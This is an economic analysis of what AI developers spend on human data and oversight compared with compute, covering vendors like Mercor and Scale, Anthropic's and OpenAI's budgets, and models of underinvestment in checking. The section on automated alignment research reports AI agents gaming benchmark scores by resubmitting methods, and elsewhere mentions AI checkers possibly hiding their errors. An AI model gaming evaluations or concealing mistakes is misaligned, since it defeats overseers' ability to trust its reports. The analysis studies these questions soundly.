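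Scale expected its sales to more than double to $2 billion in 2025. In June of that year, Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other senior staff. Some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Dataconomy lists contracts with Google and OpenAI among those it lost.

The $14.3 billion Meta paid is 10 to 16 times Scale's revenue for 2024. It bought a stake in Scale and the services of the people who ran it, so it shouldn't be counted as data spending. But Kourabi and Patel describe Scale as mostly absorbed by Meta, and any judging that Scale now does for Meta is close to in-house work. Vendor revenue will increasingly exclude this kind of spending.

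Some of the customers that left Scale may have gone to Mercor, which has grown very fast when measured by annualised revenue, meaning revenue from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a year. Mercor's annualised revenue was $100 million in March 2025, more than $450 million that September and $2 billion in June 2026.

The company's actual revenue was lower. It earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Revenue for 2025 was therefore about $361 million. An annualised $2 billion is about $167 million for June 2026, which leaves an average of $89 million a month from January to May. At the January to May average, Mercor would earn $1.1 billion in a year. An estimate of the market's size could therefore include Mercor at $1.1 billion or $2 billion,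 depending on the months used.

### Where Mercor's $614 million went

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in those six months, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Contractors received about two-thirds of the revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. That is roughly $409 million, or $2.3 million a day, compared with the $1.5 million a day that Mercor said it was paying in autumn 2025. The Kenyan workers at Sama took home a far smaller share, between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid for each hour.

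How many hours the $409 million bought depends on the average rate. At the $95 an hour that Mercor's chief executive gave in 2025, it would pay for 4.3 million hours, or about 4,100 people working full time for half a year. At $31, Mercor's estimate of average US pay for AI trainers, it would pay for 13.2 million hours, or about 12,700 full-time workers over the same period. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, so most of them must have done little or no paid work.

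Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If pay to contractors is nearly all of the direct cost, then

price to the developer = contractor's pay / (1 − gross margin)

The company forecasts further increases in its margin. The table applies them to an hour for which the contractor earns $50.

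| Period | Gross margin | Price to the developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 27% | $68 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $75 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 46% | $93 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 56% | $114 |

The price developers paid for an hour of work could therefore have risen by 9% between 2025 and mid-2026 without any rise in workers' pay. A rising margin is also consistent with Mercor keeping some of what it saved by cutting pay on its project for Meta, but the margin covers the whole company, so it doesn't show what happened on one project.

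The price of an hour need not rise as the table suggests, because a vendor can also increase its margin by selling different products. Mercor sells ready-made datasets, which it can supply to several customers after paying the contractors once. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Contractor pay takes up a smaller share of the revenue from such products. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Mercor charged a flat percentage fee. Under such a fee, its margin would rise only if the percentage went up or its mix of products changed.

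Mercor's revenue will also become a worse guide to what AI developers buy as its customers change. The company already lists the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as clients. It expects AI start-ups and large companies outside the AI industry to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

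### Does Mercor spend more on AI than on people?

Mercor sells human judgement, but it also spends heavily on AI inference. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026): "We already spend 3x as much on inference as on employee salaries". Those salaries are for Mercor's own employees and exclude the contractors who do the judging, who are a separate and probably much larger cost.

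Mercor had about $205 million left after paying its contractors in the first half of 2026. Unless it made a loss, it spent no more than that on salaries and inference combined. With inference at three times salaries, that allows at most $51 million for salaries and $154 million for inference. By this rough estimate, inference came to at most 38% of what Mercor paid contractors. It could have spent more by running at a loss, but for inference to match contractors' pay at the same ratio, salaries would have had to reach $136 million in six months, enough to pay about 1,360 employees $200,000 a year.

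Foody made the statement while announcing new funding and arguing that AI could bring double-digit economic growth, and gave no dollar amounts. A large inference bill would still make sense for this kind of vendor, because models can screen applicants, check submissions and draft material for people to correct. Some of what a developer pays for an hour of human work may therefore cover the vendor's compute.

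### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic gave a much fuller account of its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as in the first half of 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, and the operating loss was $693 million.

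Anthropic's total operating costs were therefore $16.98 billion, of which $8.03 billion went on things other than compute and infrastructure. Unless Anthropic counts data under infrastructure, that $8.03 billion includes all its payments to data vendors, along with salaries, marketing and other costs. Neither EconoTimes nor Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a figure for data purchases.

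Mercor paid its contractors $409 million over the same six months, equal to 4.6% of Anthropic's compute bill, but those contractors also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many others. Anthropic could have paid Mercor at most $559 million, or 6.2% of its compute bill, and only if no other model developer had bought from Mercor. If Anthropic had made a quarter of those purchases, it would have paid 1.6% of its compute bill. It may have spent more with other vendors than with Mercor.

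The compute bill is also too large for this comparison because it includes the cost of serving customers. At OpenAI in 2024, inference was about a quarter of compute spending. Anthropic's inference share in 2026 could be much higher, given how fast its sales have grown. If half of its bill was for R&D, the 6.2% becomes 12.5%.

Separating price from quantity makes the size of the gap easier to understand. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 for an hour on an H100, $8.945 billion would rent 3.8 billion GPU-hours. (Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, so this is only an equivalent.)

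| | Contractors at $95 an hour | Contractors at $31 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human hours paid by Mercor | 4.3 million | 13.2 million |
| Price of a human hour, in GPU-hours | 40 | 13 |
| GPU-hours Anthropic could rent per human hour | 880 | 290 |
| Contractor pay relative to Anthropic's bill | 4.6% | 4.6% |

A human hour cost much more than a GPU-hour at either rate. The total cost of human work is small because Anthropic's bill would cover hundreds of GPU-hours for every hour Mercor's contractors worked for all its customers combined.

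### OpenAI's data budget

OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025, The Information reported in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*. It also expected to spend more than $9 billion on training that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Data would therefore have cost at most about 11% as much as training.

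A different forecast for data spending is half as large. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million in one year, with OpenAI expecting to spend less later. It is unclear which year this is, or whether both forecasts count the same things. "Acquiring training data" could mean licences for news archives and books, which involve no oversight and which a budget for human data would leave out.

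OpenAI's audited accounts limit how much it could have spent on human data in 2024. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the main expense lines for that year as cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. Human data has no line of its own and presumably falls under research and development, which came to $7.81 billion. Subtracting Epoch's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute leaves $2.8 billion for researchers' pay, data and everything else. The result is rough because Epoch's estimate comes from investor documents and may not follow the same accounting rules.

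OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The payments to Microsoft were presumably mostly for compute. The other $8.59 billion had to cover staff, data and any computing power from other suppliers. If OpenAI kept to its $1 billion data budget, it spent 5% of its research and development total on data, or 12% of the part that did not go to Microsoft.

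OpenAI has since sharply raised its planned spending on compute. The forecast that accompanied the $9 billion figure put training spending in 2026 at up to $19 billion. A later forecast, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, puts it at $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. To keep data at a ninth of training spending, OpenAI would need to raise its data budget from $1 billion to about $3.6 billion in a single year, and then to $7.2 billion. If the data budget stayed at $1 billion, it would be 3% of training spending in 2026.

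### Long contracts for chips, short ones for people

Developers buy compute years in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, as Forlini reports from the filing. Of that, $417 billion is for agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. The rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. SpaceX agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

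Developers can stop buying human work within days. The thousands of people working on Mercor's project for Meta lost that work within a week. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after attackers compromised the company through one of its software suppliers in March 2026, and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子.

This difference affects how spending responds to a change in relative price. The formulas for the cheapest mix assume that a developer can adjust both inputs. But a company that has contracted for its chips until 2029 can't buy much less compute in 2027, even if human judgement has become cheaper. It can only decide how to use the chips and how much human work to add.

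Developers can adjust their spending on people within months when prices change, but their spending on compute partly reflects what they expected several years earlier. A fall in the ratio of spending on people to spending on compute from one year to the next may only mean that a large compute contract has begun.

### Is $7 billion a year plausible?

The only recent estimate for the whole market is in Will Depue's essay *A Stargate for Data*, in which he argues that data collection deserves an effort on the scale of the largest datacentre projects. Depue puts total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding AI developers' internal work, but gives no breakdown or source.

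Adding up the vendors' figures gets about half to two-thirds of the way there.

| Vendor | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mercor, 2026 | $1.2 billion (twice the first half) | $2.0 billion (June, annualised) |
| Surge, 2024 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Scale, 2024 | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Total | $3.3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Still needed to reach $7 billion | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

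The gap could come from growth at Surge since 2024 and from the many smaller vendors, including Handshake, Labelbox and the start-ups that sell RL tasks. But Scale may now earn much less from outside customers than it did in 2024. The total also includes some spending twice if vendors buy from one another.

The $7 billion estimate can also be checked against buyers' budgets. OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion, and Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion or more on RL environments, which makes about $2 billion together. The other $5 billion would have to come from Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese developers and companies outside the AI industry. That seems possible, especially if OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised their budgets since 2025, but the public numbers would fit a total of $4 billion or $5 billion just as well.

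Even $7 billion is small beside spending on compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 annualizes to $17.9 billion, and OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training. The $7 billion, which covers all the vendors' sales to all their customers, would be 14% of those two amounts combined.

The ratio of vendor spending to compute spending has probably fallen since 2024. Depue's $7 billion total for vendors is 3.4 times the combined 2024 revenue of Scale and Surge. Other vendors also sold data in 2024, so vendor spending grew less than 3.4-fold unless the current total is higher than $7 billion. Over the same two years, OpenAI's spending rose more than sixfold, from $5 billion for all R&D compute to a planned $32 billion for training alone. One developer's plans don't represent the whole industry, but Anthropic's compute bill also nearly quadrupled in a single year.

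Depue expects the trend to reverse, with AI developers spending more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026 to reach that level. Depue argues that free text on the internet is running out, that models still do badly where data is scarce, and that developers should end up investing as much in data as in compute because the two are equally important.

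The last step doesn't follow, since an essential input can still account for a small share of the budget. Depue makes a better case with the example of automating a job. A dataset that improves a model by one percentage point may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it takes the model from doing 99% of a job to all of it. If many jobs are like this, developers may pay more for each new dataset as models improve.

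Much of the forecast $100 billion would not be spent on oversight. Depue's figure includes licences for private archives, purchases of whole companies for their data, and projects like Anthropic's scanning of books.

### What the data would have cost

Some comparisons find that human work costs far more than compute because they count work the developer did not pay for. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write each model's training text from scratch. Even with very low assumed wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

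A rough calculation shows why the multiple is so large. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words. Paying people $2 an hour, about what a typical Mechanical Turk worker earned in the mid-2010s, to write them at 1,000 words an hour would cost $15 billion, or 150 times the cost of a $100 million training run.

Developers paid almost none of this, because they took most of the text from websites, books and code that people had written for other reasons. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers ought to pay, and describe the gap as a large financial liability for the companies. Their estimate should be kept separate from evidence of what developers buy, because it is an imputed cost, or what something would have cost at an assumed price. Nearly all of it is also for material that models imitate. If courts or legislators made developers pay for the text, the money would compensate writers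 and would not buy any more judgements of a model's behaviour.

Zhu and Kang also impute the cost of data in two examples that accompany their ratio. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotations. At the same assumed price, the annotations would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

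Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per sample, a tenth of the assumed price, data would cost about 3 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. The break-even price is $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, and expert work costs more than that.

The $100 price is explicitly for a sample that a person labels and that doesn't come from another model. Samples taken from public collections or written by a model can cost a few cents or nothing, as with the coding tasks that DeepSeek drew from GitHub. The compute figures also cover only the last stage of training, since $360 is too little to pretrain a useful language model. Both projects started from a model that had already taken far more compute to train.

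These examples do illustrate what a small developer faces. A company adapting a free model to a specialised job, with no existing data to copy, may well spend much more on experts than on chips. Mercor now sells to such companies, which Foody describes as starting from "a capable open model" and training it further with a fraction of a leading developer's resources. Paying people for 600 samples at $100 each would cost such a company $60,000, while halving the price of a GPU-hour would save it $180.

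## Do these prices lead developers to buy enough human oversight?

Developers probably buy too little oversight where failures mainly hurt people other than themselves and their customers, though no one appears to have measured the shortfall. A developer can recover the cost of oversight that helps sell its product, but it may gain little from preventing harm to outsiders. AI can supply some of the missing oversight cheaply. In an August 2026 experiment, AI agents found better fixes for seven well-defined failures than experienced researchers had proposed. There is much less reason to think AI can do this for failures that nobody knows how to measure.

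### Enough for whom?

A developer that minimises its own costs leaves out harm to other people. Suppose that h hours of review leave an expected harm of K/h, so that doubling the hours halves the harm. If an hour costs p and the developer bears a share s of the harm, its total cost is

p × h + s × K/h

The developer minimises this by buying √(sK/p) hours. If we count everyone's losses, the best number is √(K/p). A developer that bears a quarter of the harm therefore buys half as many hours as would be best overall. The table shows this for an hourly price of $75 and a K of $7.5 billion.

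| | Developer's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours of review | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of review | $375,000 | $750,000 |
| Expected harm to the developer | $375,000 | $187,500 |
| Expected harm to others | $1,125,000 | $562,500 |
| Total | $1,875,000 | $1,500,000 |

By buying fewer hours, the developer saves $187,500 and costs other people $562,500.

If the price of an hour of human oversight quadruples, the number of hours the developer buys and the number that would be best both halve, so the developer still buys half of what would be best. A high price for human judgement is therefore not evidence that developers buy too little of it, since everyone should use an expensive input sparingly. The shortfall arises because the developer doesn't bear some of the harm, and it applies to AI judging as well as human work.

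### Why developers may buy too little

Customers cannot easily tell how carefully a model was checked, so a developer may be unable to charge more for careful checking. Even firms that test a tool before using it can misjudge how much checking it needs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that evaluations made with hindsight understated the necessary human review by a factor of about 2.7.

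A developer can also leave the work of checking to others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes this problem in research, where an author structures an argument once but every later reader has to check it. If a developer saves 100 hours by documenting a model poorly, and 500 customers each spend an extra hour testing it, the customers together spend five times as many hours as the developer saved.

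The people who check AI output also have their own interests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how thoroughly to check an AI's output, bears the cost of checking, and has a separate payoff from the institution's. A contractor on a strict time limit may check less than the developer wants.

AI checks cost less than human checks, but they can still be expensive compared with the work they check. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), using AI to check every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to between 2.1 and 3.9 times the cost without checks. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that an AI fact-checker spends over 20 cents, mostly for web searches, to check an article that a cheap model can write for about 0.1 cents.

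A firm that judges checks only by the hours they save can also end up choosing a cheap one that lets through too many errors. When the tool in *The Checking Problem* checked its own work, people had to review only 44% of its output, the lowest share of any version, but it was also the only version that exceeded the permitted error rate.

Competition also pushes developers to buy less oversight. Suppose two developers could each delay a release by a month for more human review. If both delay, neither loses customers, but a developer that delays alone loses $50 million in sales to the other. Each may then skip the extra review, even if both would prefer a rule that required it.

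A company's legal form may offset some of this pressure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will not slow its development unilaterally, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

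### A model of cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader case that checking will fall behind. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) They model the whole economy, not just AI training. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing capacity

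cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

A firm uses AI for a task when the cost to automate it is below a worker's wage. The firm pays for a check when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking that task.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work unchecked |
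| A worker is cheaper than AI | People do work that others can check | People do work that others cannot check |

More computing capacity moves tasks from the bottom row to the top one, but doesn't make human checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become more expensive, because AI takes over the junior work that gives people experience. Suppose a check costs $500 and the firm's budget is $600. If experts' experience halves, the check costs $1,000 and the firm stops paying for it. More experienced experts don't necessarily make checks cheaper. One who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour raises the cost of a check by 50%.

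The harm in the model comes from AI work that is both unchecked and contrary to what people wanted:

harmful output = (1 − share aligned with human intent) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work

Suppose AI does a million tasks, people check 600,000 of them, and 5% of the work goes against what people wanted. The 400,000 unchecked tasks then include 20,000 harmful ones. If AI does four million tasks and people still check only 600,000, the number of unchecked harmful tasks rises to 170,000, which is 8.5 times as many.

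These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing capacity as given in their core model. The crucial question here is whether competition makes firms set that budget too low, but they only sketch that part of the argument and leave the full treatment for a later version. Their cost formula also includes the expert's wage for the whole time until a result is known, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible throughout. However, a few hours of review may catch most errors in a project that takes years.

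Catalini and colleagues are pessimistic about AI checking AI because the two may share blind spots. In their model, AI checking multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from human intent by a penalty, κ, which they assume is much greater than 1 but don't estimate. Drift also depends on the gap between what AI can do and what people can check. If AI checking really closed nine tenths of that gap and κ were 5, drift would fall by half. They conclude that drift would rise because they assume AI checking only appears to close the gap. Experiments have found that AI judges repeat their mistakes, but the size of the penalty probably varies a lot between tasks.

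Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, called the paper fun and full of ideas in the newsletter *Import AI 447*, but wondered whether its economic theory was "theory slop", included more for show than to support the argument. Catalini and colleagues credit four AI systems with helping on the manuscript.

*Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with AI help, makes two more specific objections. The first is that AI as capable as the paper predicts could check its own work, which would remove the bottleneck. That would be true only if the AI also had no reason to hide its errors and didn't keep missing the same ones when it checked. The second is that lawyers, doctors and engineers already risk their careers if they sign off on unchecked work. This is a good reply for professionals who use AI, but their licensing rules don't apply to the company that trained it.

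### What could make up the shortfall

If liability law made developers pay for all the harm their models cause, s would equal 1 and they would buy the best number of hours out of self-interest. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a failure would cause $10 billion of harm and the developer could pay only $2 billion, it bears a fifth of the harm and buys about 45% of the best number of hours. Victims may also struggle to prove which decision in training caused their loss. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in October 2025 (*Insuring the Fallback*, 2026).

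Customers who bear the cost of errors can reward a developer for reliability. In *The Checking Problem*, a firm had to review all the output of a plain tool, but only 49% if the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence. A firm that spends $200,000 a year on review would save $102,000 with the second tool, and the developer could charge the firm for part of that saving. But customers don't always check the output. MIT Sloan notes that companies often release AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed.

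Developers also buy human judgement because it makes models more capable. A doctor who corrects a model's medical answers makes it both safer and easier to sell. Safety and sales conflict when users like the model's flaw. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an educational AI that raises satisfaction scores by handing students the answers, so that they learn less. If a developer pays people to choose the answers students prefer, buying more human judgement could make this worse.

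### AI researchers against human ones

AI oversight could also be better than human oversight. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to fix ten failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received scores on several benchmarks. The researchers disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

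On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the people closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

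The AI's hourly price was far lower, but it also worked for many more hours:

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price per hour | $4 | $150 |
| Maximum hours per failure | 240 | about 34 |
| Maximum cost per failure | $960 | about $5,100 |

Although the hourly prices differ 37-fold, the costs differ roughly fivefold. The AI cost excludes the chips used to train the models, and the human cost excludes the work of implementing the ideas. In an earlier project at Anthropic, AI researchers cost $22 an hour with training included. At that rate, 240 hours would cost $5,280, about as much as the human ideas cost.

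The comparison also favours the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for having people choose the benchmarks, AI search for methods and people refine those methods. Someone also has to watch the agents, since a monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score.

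In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The training used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, which would cost about $940,000 at 67 cents each. A developer that buys fewer human judgements does not necessarily oversee its models less well, although this test covered only the same ten failures.

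All of this requires a good measure of the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such measure. Without one, even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, and developers would wrongly believe that they had succeeded. Models' results on TASTE suggest that they are still weak at the kind of judgement this research needs.

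Human work may therefore be most valuable for discovering new failures and building tests for them. Developers have a reason to spend too little on this, because a published benchmark helps their competitors as much as it helps them.

### How much of the money goes to safety?

No developer appears to publish the share of its human-data spending that goes to safety. The Claude Opus 5 system card doesn't give the hours or cost of paid safety testing, and Innodata's accounts don't separate safety work from other work.

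Anthropic published one of the few breakdowns of human and AI labelling in its 2022 experiment with written principles. Safety accounted for 57% of the comparisons, and an AI judge labelled all of them. This was a research project, so it is weak evidence about product budgets in 2026, but it shows that a developer can work a lot on safety while buying few human judgements about it.

The share would also depend on what counts as safety. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on adversarial testing, $30 million on correcting false statements and $60 million on improving legal and financial work. Safety's share is 10% if it means only the testing, and 40% if it includes the corrections. Neither figure would show whether spending another $1 million on safety would prevent more than $1 million of harm.

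### Matching remedies to problems

Disclosure would help outsiders see what developers buy, but a total in dollars would be of little use. The rise in Mercor's margin between 2025 and mid-2026, for example, could have raised a developer's bill by 9% without adding any hours of human judgement. To be useful, developers' reports would need to list hours, pay and vendors' fees separately and explain what the work was for. They would also need to cover AI judging, because otherwise a developer that replaced poor human labels with better AI ones would appear to have cut its oversight. If investors or regulators rewarded high totals, developers might just buy more cheap hours.

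An outside audit can check the quality of labels, which spending figures cannot show. If a set of labels is about 80% accurate, an auditor could have experts redo 400 of them to estimate its accuracy with a margin of error of about four percentage points. At $30 per judgement, this would cost $12,000, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The auditor also needs experts who can recognise a right answer and access to the labels. An audit changes little unless customers, insurers or regulators act on the results. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but wants other measures to apply to the whole industry.

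A rule requiring human review prevents developers from gaining a competitive advantage by skipping it, but the review can be extremely expensive. If it costs $250 for a person to read one long agent transcript, reading a million would cost $250 million, and reading 1% of them would cost $2.5 million. Such a rule also sets the number of review hours without ensuring that reviewers pay attention, and people who see an AI's suggestions often adopt them.

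A rule that limited the error rate, measured on a sample that people check independently, would let developers use whichever mix of people and AI met the limit most cheaply. It would also preserve developers' incentive to build tools that are easier to check. If the law made them review everything, a tool that let them safely skip half would save them no money.

Developers that blame competition for their choices should welcome rules that bind everyone, but they may still prefer weak ones. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker law that took effect in 2026.
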